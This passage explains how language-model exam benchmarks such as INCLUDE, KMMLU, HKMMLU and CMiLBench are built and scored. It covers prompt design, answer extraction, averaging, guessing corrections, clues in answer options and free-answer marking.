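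About 60 percent of the items in INCLUDE are new. The rest come from published benchmarks, including CMMLU and ArabicMMLU, so a developer who reports scores on both CMMLU and the Chinese part of INCLUDE may be counting some questions twice. A subset of 22,635 items is intended for routine use. It has at most 550 items per language, with up to 500 on regional subjects and 50 on science and mathematics.

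On this subset GPT-4o scored about 77 percent overall, with large differences between languages and between exams in the same language. In Persian it scored 43.2 percent on professional certification exams but more than 66 percent in geography and sociology. Scores are hard to compare across languages because, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, the mix of subjects and the difficulty of the exams vary. If a model scores ten points lower in Greek than in Italian, nobody can tell from INCLUDE alone whether its Greek is worse or the Greek exams are harder.

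They partly got around this by comparing history exams, since many countries test both national and world history. The subject and the language stay the same, and only the region changes. GPT-4o did better on world history than on national history in every language they compared except Telugu. This suggests that the model knew less about the individual countries than about the world, but national history exams may also go into more detail, and there are no human scores to check that.

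Scores on INCLUDE can also depend on how much the model is allowed to write. When Romanou and colleagues raised GPT-4o's limit from 50 tokens to 512, its average score rose by 3.1 points and its Uzbek score by 17.2. In some languages the model tended to explain its reasoning first, and the shorter limit cut it off before it answered.

The Korean benchmark *KMMLU* illustrates how design choices affect a score. Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) gathered 371,002 questions from 533 sources, mostly licensing exams, along with the civil service aptitude test and the university entrance exam. Removing duplicates and badly extracted questions left 243,777. For about 90 percent of the exams, they also had results from real candidates, who averaged 62.6 percent correct. They used these results to choose the test questions, taking the 35,030 that candidates had found hardest.

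GPT-4 scored 59.95 percent on this test and 71 percent on CMMLU. The gap doesn't show that GPT-4 was much weaker in Korean than in Chinese, because the Korean questions are the hardest of a large pool and CMMLU's weren't selected that way. Comparisons between models within KMMLU are safer. On Korean history, GPT-4 got 35 percent and HyperCLOVA X, which the Korean company Naver built for Korean, got 44, even though GPT-4 was the stronger model overall.

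KMMLU has two successors. *KLEAR* (2026) reports that the revised version, KMMLU-Redux, contains 2,587 questions and deals with ambiguous questions, wrong answers and leaked answers in the original. KMMLU-Pro has 2,822 questions from the exams for 14 professions, including law, medicine and accounting. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) applies the exams' official pass criteria to show whether a model would have qualified.

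### Hong Kong, and the minority languages of China

A benchmark "in Chinese" has the same problem on a smaller scale. C-Eval and CMMLU are written in Simplified characters, and their questions are mostly about mainland China. People in Hong Kong write in Traditional characters and mostly speak Cantonese, and the courts there apply different laws.

*Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces HKMMLU, a benchmark for users in Hong Kong. It has 26,698 questions in 66 subjects. Sources include local school exams, the Hong Kong university entrance exam and civic quizzes. A little over 30 percent of the questions come from a Taiwanese benchmark, with questions about Taiwan removed and the characters converted to Hong Kong usage. HKMMLU also includes 90,550 translation exercises between Mandarin and Cantonese.

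DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, with 74.8 percent, followed by GPT-4o with 70.3. Most models did worse than on CMMLU. Cao and colleagues attribute this partly to a poor understanding of Traditional Chinese, but their own data hardly support that. When they had GPT-4o convert all the questions into Simplified Chinese and retested the models, the average over 20 models went from 57.0 to 56.7 percent. It should have risen if the script had been the obstacle. The lower results probably reflect missing knowledge of Hong Kong, or harder questions.

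To judge the difficulty, the team gave 100 questions about Hong Kong to 24 local people with post-secondary degrees. They effectively tied with DeepSeek-V3, averaging 57.9 percent to its 57.0. People did somewhat better than the model on the questions in Cantonese, scoring 63.4 percent to its 59.2, though 100 questions are too few to conclude much from that difference.

The translation exercises showed that GPT-4o could read Cantonese well but wrote it badly, a weakness that multiple-choice scores could not have shown. On an average of three standard measures of translation quality, it scored 71.1 from Cantonese into Mandarin but only 41.1 in the other direction. Llama-3-Taiwan-70B, which had extra training on text from Taiwan, was almost equally good in both directions (64.9 and 62.1), although it scored lower than GPT-4o on the exam questions.

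*Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines translated questions and local material in CMiLBench, a benchmark for Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. Of its 24,663 items, 57 percent are translations of Chinese benchmarks, 11 percent come from older datasets, and 32 percent come from material in or about the three languages, such as official language tests and books on history, folklore and traditional medicine. A translation program drafted the translated items, and linguists corrected them line by line.

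Two of the 17 tasks are well suited to a comparison. In each language, one has 1,500 multiple-choice questions of general knowledge translated from CMMLU, and the other has 1,500 multiple-choice questions about the minority's own history, medicine and other specialist subjects. Four of the strongest models scored as follows, in percent:

| Model | Tibetan, translated | Tibetan, local | Mongolian, translated | Mongolian, local | Uyghur, translated | Uyghur, local |
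|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.9 | 53.1 | 71.0 | 56.7 | 84.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 40.9 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 61.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.3 | 37.9 | 28.6 | 24.1 | 71.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40.7 | 33.2 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 58.1 | 47.7 |

Scores varied widely between models. On the translated questions in Tibetan, Gemini 3 Flash beat GPT-5.1 by almost 39 points. In Mongolian, which the benchmark prints in the traditional vertical script, three of the four models scored not far above guessing. Good results in Chinese and English did not carry over to these languages. The models date from late 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since, so the gaps may have narrowed.

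The gap between scores on translated and local questions depends on how well a model reads the language. For Gemini 3 Flash it is 29 points in Tibetan. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Mongolian it is practically zero, probably because the model could not read either set, not because it knows Mongolian history as well as general science. Li, Cao and colleagues report an average gap of 11 to 14 points between translated and minority knowledge tasks. On these two sets of questions, the average over all 14 models is only three to seven points, because most of the models already scored so low on the translated questions.

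### 85 percent on one test and 70 on the other

Suppose a model scores 85 percent on a Korean translation of MMLU and 70 percent on a set of Korean exams. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Language skill.** The model may be weak in Korean. Since both tests are in Korean, this should lower both scores, and it explains the gap only if the local exams use more difficult language.
- **Local knowledge.** The model may not know Korean law, history or building regulations.
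- **Item difficulty.** The local exams may simply be harder, for Koreans as well as for models.
- **Translation faults.** Mistakes usually make questions harder to answer. They would then lower the 85, and the real gap would be larger than 15 points.

To separate these, the tester needs more than two scores. First, a professional corrects the Korean version of the translated test. Next, the tester divides the local exam into questions that depend on Korea and questions that do not, such as those on physics. Finally, the model takes everything in English too, with professional translations of the local questions. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

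| Questions | In Korean | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Translated test, as published | 85 | 88 |
| Translated test, corrected | 87 | 88 |
| Local exam, neutral half | 80 | 81 |
| Local exam, Korean half | 60 | 61 |

Correcting the translation raises the model's score on the translated test by two points, which widens the gap with the local exam from 15 points to 17. The model then scores only one point higher in English than in Korean on each set of questions, so its Korean is fine and language explains none of the gap. On neutral questions, it scores seven points lower on the local exam than on the translated test, which suggests that the local questions are harder. It scores another 20 points lower on questions specific to Korea. These make up half of the exam, so they lower the overall score by ten points, which accounts for the rest of the gap.

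One doubt remains, because the Korean half might be harder for everyone. To settle this, the tester can give a sample of all the questions to Korean candidates. If they do equally well on both halves of the local exam, the model's 20-point drop is a lack of local knowledge. If they drop by 20 points too, it is difficulty. (The tester should also leave questions about American law and the like out of the translated test, or they will muddy the comparison.)

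Gemini's scores in Tibetan, 81.9 and 53.1 percent, are a real case of this kind, but much of the table is missing. The model evidently reads Tibetan well enough to answer general questions. But there are no scores for the local questions in Chinese, and none for Tibetan readers, who might also struggle with questions about medical prescriptions and historical regimes. Gemini may also have seen the CMMLU questions in Chinese, since they have been public with their answers since 2023. A lack of local knowledge probably explains much of the 29-point gap, but we can't tell how much from these data.

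The Korean professional exams allow a rougher version of the same check, by subject. *KMMMU* (2026), a paper on Korean exam questions with pictures, reports that the KMMLU-Pro team found a small gap in medicine and a much larger one in law when it compared scores on OpenAI's translated MMMLU with scores on the Korean exams. If the models were weak in Korean, or if Korean licensing exams were generally harder, the medical scores would have been lower too. Law differs between Korea and the United States much more than medicine does, so local knowledge is the best explanation for most of the gap in law.

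## Putting the questions to a model and scoring the answers

A benchmark comes as a file of questions, options and answers. To score a model, a tester has to turn each question into a prompt, run the model, find the answer in its output and average the results. Each step has several reasonable methods, and the choice of method can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

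### The prompt

Take the acid-and-alkali question from C-Eval's development split. In a real run it would be one of the solved examples, but suppose it were a test question. In English, the prompt that Huang and colleagues used in 2023 would look roughly like this:

```
Below are multiple-choice questions from a Chinese exam in
high-school chemistry. Choose the correct answer.

[five solved questions, each with four options and a last
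line such as "Answer: C"]

At 25 °C, a strong acid of pH 2 and a strong alkali of pH 13
are mixed, and the mixture has a pH of 11. Ignoring changes in
volume, the ratio of acid to alkali by volume is ____
A. 11:1
B. 9:1
C. 1:11
D. 1:9
Answer:
```

The prompt ends with "Answer:" because a language model continues text. After five solved questions that each end in a letter, the most likely continuation is another letter. For zero-shot testing, the tester removes only the five solved questions.

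If the model is to reason before answering, the last line becomes "Answer: Let's think step by step", followed by "1." for the first step. The solved examples then also contain numbered steps, and each ends with a sentence like "So the answer is B." For this question, a good continuation would set up the equation from the worked solution, 0.1y − 0.01x = 0.001(x + y), with x litres of acid and y of alkali, and solve it to get 9 : 1, which is option B. A model that gets one sign wrong and writes 0.001(y − x) on the right gets 11 : 1, which is option A.

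Worked solutions make a prompt long, so when five examples exceeded the amount of text a model could take in, Huang and colleagues used as many as fit. Prompt length varies a lot by subject. In EvalScope's current version of C-Eval, a prompt with five examples averages 6,272 characters in advanced mathematics and 760 in moral education.

### Two ways to read the answer

A straightforward way to score a multiple-choice answer is to let the model write freely and have a program search the text for a letter. This works when the model writes "So the answer is B", but if it writes "the ratio is 9:1" and never names a letter, a simple search finds nothing and the model gets no credit for a correct answer.

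*ABCD* (2026) describes the standard rule for the ten-option MMLU-Pro, which looks for "answer is" and then a letter. The rule worked on more than 95 percent of outputs for most models, but on only 70 to 80 percent for two DeepSeek models. When the earlier patterns fail, MMLU-Pro's program takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. This looser search may therefore record the pronoun "I" as the answer.

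Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the rule for finding the answer in a response can change the score on its own. He had the small model Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 school arithmetic problems once, saved the outputs, and marked them by three rules. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.4 percent, and taking the number after a prescribed marker gave 87.9 percent. A looser rule, which searched for equals signs and phrases like "answer is", often picked up an intermediate result and gave 54.6 percent. Letters are probably easier to find than numbers, so the differences between rules should usually be smaller on a multiple-choice exam.

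Some testers now have a second model read the answer. It can match "the ratio is 9:1" to option B, but it might also supply an answer that the first model never gave, so its readings need to be checked against human judgements. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared a model's verdicts and a text search with 1,200 human judgements, and relied on the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses a small OpenAI model to read the answers, and falls back on text patterns if that model returns nothing.

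The other way is to use the model's next-token probabilities instead of having it write a reply. After "Answer:", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For the chemistry question, these might be 0.40 for B, 0.25 for D, 0.06 for A and 0.04 for C, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other tokens (the numbers are invented). The tester ignores the other tokens and counts the most likely letter, B, as the answer. C-Eval's documentation recommends this method for models without instruction training when there are no solved examples, because such models often don't reply in the expected form.

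Comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters always produces an answer, even if the model would have written something else. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post about its ranking of open models, gives an example in which the most likely next word was "Zygote". The model was still marked correct because the correct letter was more probable than the other three.

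Comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters can be misleading for chat models. If a model tends to begin "I believe the answer is B", it puts nearly all its probability on "I", and the probabilities left for the letters may not reflect the answer it was going to give. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes this problem and another, in which the model begins with "A" but only as the first word of a sentence. Studies also differ in how they handle the space before the letter. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), some treat it as a separate token and others do not. Many commercial services don't reveal probabilities, so *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, had to leave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of this comparison.

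The usual way of comparing letter probabilities doesn't work with written-out reasoning, because the program reads the probabilities right after "Answer:". In a reasoning prompt, the next token there is the first word of the reasoning, and the letter comes perhaps two hundred tokens later, at a position that depends on what the model writes. Comparing letters at the start would measure the model's guess before it had worked through the problem. A tester could compare them after the reasoning instead, but the model would already have generated the text, so the shortcut would save almost no computation.

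Whichever method the tester uses, only the letter of the chosen answer counts toward the score. Huang and colleagues give an example from computer architecture in which memory cell 2500H contains 3500H, and the question asks for the operand at address 2500H. The model only had to look up the value, but it subtracted one address from another, called the result the address of the current instruction, and added it to 2500H. This nonsensical reasoning produced the correct answer, 3500H.

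### What examples and reasoning did in 2023

Huang and colleagues ran most of their models in three settings. These are the C-Eval averages for four of them, in percent:

| Model | No examples | Five examples | Five examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| ChatGPT | 51.0 | 54.4 | 50.0 |
| GLM-130B | 44.0 | 40.3 | 28.8 |
| Claude-instant | 40.6 | 45.9 | 44.5 |

GLM-130B beat Claude-instant by 3.4 points without examples but lost by 5.6 points with five. The examples raised the scores of six of the eleven models and lowered those of the other five, all of which had some instruction training. Huang and colleagues suspected that this training had contained too few prompts with solved examples. That would explain why GPT-4 and Claude, which were also trained to follow instructions, gained from the examples, but nobody tested this explanation.

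Having models write out their reasoning raised scores in some subjects and lowered them in others. With five examples in the prompt either way, GPT-4's score rose from 50.6 to 60.2 percent in college physics and from 53.6 to 62.0 in probability and statistics, but fell from 81.1 to 71.4 in middle-school chemistry and from 77.8 to 69.3 in high-school politics. No model's average score rose by more than a tenth of a point. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the many subjects that need little reasoning and to models that had not learned to use written reasoning.

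One of their success stories looks doubtful. They report that reasoning took ChatGLM-6B from 20.2 to 41.0 percent in middle-school physics. But 20.2 is below what guessing would score, and the same table gives the model 3.4 percent in middle-school mathematics without reasoning. A model that knew no mathematics at all would get about 25. The program was almost certainly failing to find a letter in much of the output, so the reasoning prompt may have helped mainly by making the answers readable. (The model's science scores in that table average 23 percent, whereas the paper's summary gives 30.4, so the two probably come from different runs or different search rules.)

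*To CoT or not to CoT* (2024) later supported the general pattern. It tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found that reasoning helped mostly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Reasoning should therefore help with questions like the chemistry one.

### Models that reason by default

Many newer models reason before they answer without being told to. Some let the user choose whether they do. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a family of models with a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. For a finished chat model, the choice of mode has largely replaced the choice between a plain prompt and "let's think step by step". However, turning reasoning off isn't fully reliable, as *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models keep reasoning in their visible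 text when told not to.

EvalScope's template for C-Eval suits both kinds of model. It includes five solved examples with explanations and an instruction to put the answer's letter on the last line of the response, so the program can find it however much text comes before.

The wording of the prompt seems to matter less for these models. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and degrees of randomness on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. With so few questions, chance could explain that spread, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

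The amount a model is allowed to write now matters more. Verma gave Qwen3-8B a limit of 256 tokens on the arithmetic problems with thinking switched on. The model used all of them on reasoning and scored 8.4 percent. The largest gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, and Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models set lower limits. Other providers returned empty or cut-off responses. One ignored the setting for how hard the model should think, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A tester who sees only the final percentage would mistake any of these faults for a weakness of the model.

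### Averaging over subjects or over questions

C-Eval's headline score is the average of 52 subject scores. The alternative is to pool all the questions and report the share answered correctly. Two subjects are enough to show the difference. GPT-4 got 85 of 108 test questions right in middle-school geography and 336 of 497 in college economics:

| | Correct | Questions | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
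| Middle-school geography | 85 | 108 | 78.7 |
| College economics | 336 | 497 | 67.6 |
| Average over subjects | | | 73.2 |
| Average over questions | 421 | 605 | 69.6 |

The second average is lower because economics questions count for more in it. Over all 52 subjects, the differences mostly cancel out. Weighting each subject by its size lowers GPT-4's score only slightly, from 66.4 percent to about 66.0 percent, but some models on a leaderboard are closer together than that.

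Either average is valid, but the publisher has to say which one it used, and even that may not be enough to reproduce the score. In Hugging Face's *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023), a user averaged the subject scores and could not reproduce the leaderboard's figure. The staff replied that the figure was the average of the subject scores.

### One model, three MMLU scores

The best-documented case of programs disagreeing concerns LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta. On Hugging Face's leaderboard its MMLU score was far below the one in Meta's own paper. To find out why, Hugging Face ran several models through three programs: the original code from MMLU's creators, HELM from Stanford University, and the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used. Three of the results, in percent:

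| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

All three programs gave the model the same questions and five solved examples. Their prompts differed slightly. For instance, one lacked the line that names the subject, and two put "Question:" before the question. The programs differed more in how they read the answer. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM had the model produce a letter, and the Harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "B. 9:1", by adding up their tokens' log probabilities. Long answers tend to get lower totals because they contain more tokens. A tester can correct for this by dividing each total by the number of tokens.

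LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower in the Harness than in the other two programs, which put it behind Falcon-40B, a model it beat comfortably in the other two. But GPT-NeoX-20B, a weak model that scored barely above guessing in the other programs, did better in the Harness. EleutherAI's community then changed the Harness to match the original code. Comparing whole answers is still useful for testing small models. A set of test scripts on Hugging Face that covers C-Eval and CMMLU scores MMLU this way, with no letters in the prompt, because letters gave mostly random results for small models.

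Using a shared program doesn't make everyone's scores match either. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested 25 models with one setup and compared the results with those the developers had published. The two scores were within two points of each other for 18 models, and the largest gap was five points, for Claude 2.1. All eight commercial models scored lower than their developers had reported, while 13 of the 17 open ones scored slightly higher. The companies may have found prompts that suited their models, or HELM's plain prompt may have suited those models badly. Claude 3 answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang told it to give a single letter.

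They also describe how the prompting setting could change which model scored higher. Google announced 90.0 percent for Gemini Ultra, using a special reasoning method, and compared it with GPT-4's score with five plain examples. In that simpler setting, Gemini Ultra got 83.7 percent, below the 86.4 percent OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

### How much the setup still matters in 2026

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open models the same 3,679 four-option questions, from MMLU and three similar benchmarks, in 26 setups. The setups varied the prompt format, the scoring method and the order of the options. The strongest model, gemma4-31b, scored between 31 and 89 percent depending on the setup. The scoring method made the most difference. Comparing the probabilities of whole answers, instead of reading generated text, moved gemma4-31b from first place to ninth or tenth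 and Mixtral-8x7B from eleventh to the top two.

Discarding those two setups, on the grounds that whole-answer probabilities are a bad way to test chat models, still leaves 24 that produce different winners. In two prompts that differed only in how they labelled the options, gemma4-31b came first with letters and qwen3-14b with numbers. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so some of the variation may come from formatting rather than the models' knowledge. The models were also fairly small, with 70 billion parameters at most, and none was a leading commercial model.

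Neither way of reading answers gives every model a higher score. In the cybersecurity audit, Gemma-4 scored 86.6 percent by letter probabilities and 45.7 percent by generated text, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2 and 85.9 percent respectively. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions and got between 75.2 and 77.2 percent from three sensible setups. A fourth setup gave 21.1 percent, less than guessing would, because it put the question in chat format and looked for the letter at the start of the reply, where this model didn't reliably put it. A similar mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so no fixed adjustment can correct for it across models.

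The order of the solved examples can also affect the score. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five MMLU examples in five different orders, and the model's score ranged from 35.8 to 69.8 percent. The benchmark's own order gave the lowest score. This result covers only one small model and five orders, and such a large effect suggests that something in the setup didn't suit the model.

Most changes have smaller effects than these. The cybersecurity audit tested ten models on one task with no examples, with four examples and with written reasoning. The gap between a model's best and worst score reached 40 points, but the median gap was 7. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores under the same benchmark name differ between programs, but differ much less when a separate model judges the same outputs. Much of the difference therefore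 comes from how the programs find the answers in the outputs.

### What a published score must state

Few published scores come with enough detail to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 5,079 reported results on MMLU-Pro, and 98 percent lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open models. Of these, 22 copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, and only eight re-ran the rival models in one setup. Publishing a model's outputs also helps others check its scores. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which compares results record by record, found official scores of zero for a model called Pythia where the recorded responses were empty. A local run of the same test produced text and a low but nonzero score.

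For someone else to compare a score with their own, the publisher has to state:

- the exact model version, and the provider if another company ran it;
- the split and the number of questions, since EvalScope's C-Eval score comes from the validation split and the official one from the test split;
- the full prompt, including the solved examples and their order;
- whether the model reasoned, at what level of effort, how many tokens it could write, and how many responses hit that limit;
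- how the program read the answers, with the exact search rule or the probabilities it compared, and what it did with unreadable responses;
- the randomness setting and the number of runs;
- whether the average is over subjects or over questions;
- the name and version of the evaluation program, and of the software that ran the model;
- which scores in a comparison the publisher measured and which it copied.

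The software that runs the model can also affect its score. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's score on the arithmetic problems varied by 16.6 points across five such programs. If a report leaves out most of this list, the safest figures to rely on are usually the differences between models that one team ran in one setup.

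## Guessing, clues in the options and wrong answer keys

An exam score can mislead even when the model has never seen the questions. Lucky guesses and options that give away the answer raise the score, while wrong answer keys mostly lower it. These errors can partly cancel out, so a plausible score doesn't show that the test is sound.

### Guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks one of the four options at random on the rest. It gets all of the known questions right and a quarter of the others, so

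accuracy = k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.25 + 0.75k.

Solving for k, the share of answers a model knows, gives k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. By this estimate, GPT-4, which scored 66.4 percent on C-Eval, knew about 55 percent of the answers, and a model that scores 34.7 percent knows about 13 percent. GPT-4 therefore knew more than four times as many answers, although its score is less than twice as high.

The correction can't change the order of models that answered every question on the same test, because a higher accuracy always gives a higher k. It matters more for comparisons between tests. With ten options, the formula becomes 0.1 + 0.9k, so a score of 40 percent implies that the model answered 33 percent of the questions without guessing, compared with 20 percent on a four-option test.

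Real models don't guess at random, though. A model that can rule out two options, as in the Lorenz curve question, has an even chance with the other two. The opposite also happens. A distractor that matches a common mistake, like the inverted ratio in the acid-and-alkali problem, can make a model do worse than a coin-tosser. The estimate of k depends heavily on which of these is more common:

| On questions it can't answer, the model | Chance of a right answer | Share known at a score of 66.4 percent |
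|---|---|---|
| usually falls for a tempting distractor | 10% | 63% |
| guesses blindly | 25% | 55% |
| rules out two options, then guesses | 50% | 33% |

So k is a rough figure. It is most useful when it is clearly negative, because a share of known answers cannot be below zero. In that case, either the distractors led the model to wrong answers or the program could not parse the model's replies, as probably happened with ChatGLM-6B in middle-school physics.

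Plain accuracy also gives a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know, while a random guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark on average. If two models each know 60 percent of the answers, and one declines the remaining questions while the other guesses, they score 60 and about 70 percent. Most people with a legal or medical question would be better off with the model that scored 60.

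Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, introduced a test in *AA-Omniscience* that deducts points for wrong answers. Each question asks for a short fact, such as a date or a name, in a field like law, health or software, with no options to choose from. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. A correct answer scores 1, an incorrect answer scores −1, and a partial answer or a refusal scores 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from answering, so it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

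The net score runs from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of the score. They also report what they call the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong, partial and missing answers.

Leading models differed widely on this measure in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published three weeks later, gives 59 percent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. All these rates are for the models' high or maximum reasoning settings.

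Accuracy alone doesn't show how many questions a model got wrong and how many it left unanswered. On Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68 percent and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46, so it must have got about 22 questions in every 100 wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the same net score, with about 48 right and only two wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does to the user. If it does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable 5.1 nets 2 points per 100 questions and Argon nets 42, but if wrong answers do no harm, Fable 5.1 is 20 points ahead.

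These rates don't carry over to C-Eval or CMMLU, because a wild guess almost always fails on an open question but often succeeds when there are four options. The model may also have been quite sure of a wrong answer rather than guessing.

A tester can find out how much of a model's score on a four-option exam comes from guessing by running the exam twice. The second run adds a fifth option, "I don't know", and a warning that a wrong answer loses one mark. The tester then reports the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can apply their own penalty. Artificial Analysis runs a test of this kind, using multiple-choice questions from a very hard academic exam with an option to decline. The method works only for models that follow instructions, because a base model may ignore the warning.

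### Clues in the options

Practised exam candidates know that the longest or most carefully worded option is often the right one. A language model can pick up such habits too, and may then find the answer without understanding the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how far this can go. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option while showing it only the options. Where a benchmark had no training questions, they trained on half of the test and scored the model on the other half. The results, in percent:

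| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and they seem to have made the right answer easier to spot. By the guessing formula, the trained model could identify the right answer without reading the question for about 19 percent of MMLU and about 34 percent of MMLU-Pro. For an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, the figure was 61 percent.

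Some of a model's score from the options alone reflects knowledge of the subject. Two of the options in the Lorenz curve question are false whatever the question is, and a model that has learned some economics can reject them. An options-only score doesn't distinguish this knowledge from a habit such as picking the odd one out. It also shows only that the options contain clues, which a model may not use when it can read the question.

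The one Chinese experiment at hand found almost no sign that models could pick the right answer from the options alone. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition*, gave six small chat models the options from M3KE, a Chinese exam collection from 2023, without the questions. In every subject area and at every level of education, all six models scored between 24 and 31 percent, compared with 25 for guessing. With the questions, most scored between 40 and 64.

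That doesn't show that M3KE is free of clues, because nobody had trained these models to look for them. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro from 23 percent, when Chandak and colleagues simply asked it to choose, to 41 percent. Human exam writers may well leave fewer clues than GPT-4 Turbo did, but showing that would require the same experiment on M3KE or C-Eval.

Liu and colleagues also shuffled the options, which should make no difference to a model that can answer the question. Most scores fell. Baichuan2-7B lost between three and eight points in each of the four subject areas, while ChatGLM2-6B lost two points in arts and humanities but hardly changed elsewhere. The largest gain and the largest loss were both on primary school questions, where the original ChatGLM-6B gained six points and Baichuan2-7B lost nine. They tried only one new order, so it is hard to say how much of this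 is chance.

A model that defaults to C on questions it cannot answer will do better on a test in which C is the right answer unusually often. Shuffling the options removes this advantage by spreading the right answers more evenly. A model may also do better with the original order because it has memorised it, in which case the test has leaked.

Both problems are easy to check for. C-Eval's validation split has 1,346 questions, so a model that sees only the options and guesses blindly should score between about 22.6 and 27.4 percent. A score well above that means the options contain clues or the model has seen the questions before. For option order, the tester can ask each question four times, moving the right answer from A to B, C and D, and count only the questions the model gets right every time. A blind guesser passes one question in 256 (0.25⁴), and a model that always picks C passes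 none, so this also removes almost all the credit for guessing. Artificial Analysis has a similar test called AA-Symmetry, which also rewords the options and negates the question.

### Marking free answers against a key

The most thorough way to remove clues in the options is to leave the options out. Chandak and colleagues recommend a method in which the model gets only the question and writes an answer. A second model then checks whether this matches the reference answer. This is easier than marking without a key, since the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

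They first tried it on a set of mathematics problems, where a program can check free answers exactly. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer the hardest problems and marked it by several methods. Then they compared each method's verdicts with the program's, question by question, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance:

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A very small model compares the answer with the key | 0.97 |
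| A very large model marks the answer without a key | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option on its own, as right or wrong | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Of the errors in multiple-choice scoring, 85 percent gave credit for a problem that the model could not solve unaided. The comparison is a bit unfair to multiple choice. The second models in the table mark the same written answers as the program does, while a multiple-choice test makes the model answer again, and its answer might change even on an identical prompt. Still, that variation would produce errors in both directions, and most of these errors gave too much credit.

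No program can supply the correct marks for answers written in words, so people marked 800 answers from four models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They spent more than a minute on each answer and used web searches and calculators. The best models used as markers agreed with the human markers about as well as the human markers agreed with each other.

Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than a fifth when the questions had no answer options, and the best models scored about 60 percent. Blind guessing explains part of the drop. A model that knows 60 percent of the answers should score 70 percent with four options, because it would guess a quarter of the others correctly, but the best models must have scored at least 75 percent. The rest of the drop presumably comes from ruling out options, from clues in the options, or from answers that a model can recognise but not produce.

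Marking free answers cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote less. When a model's own answer to a multiple-choice question is not among the options, it tends to start again or examine the options one by one, and the extra text adds to the cost. A serious drawback of free answers is that many exam questions, such as "Which of the following is correct?", make no sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions, and science and mathematics made up a larger share of those left. They also did not test whether the marker would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers given at once.

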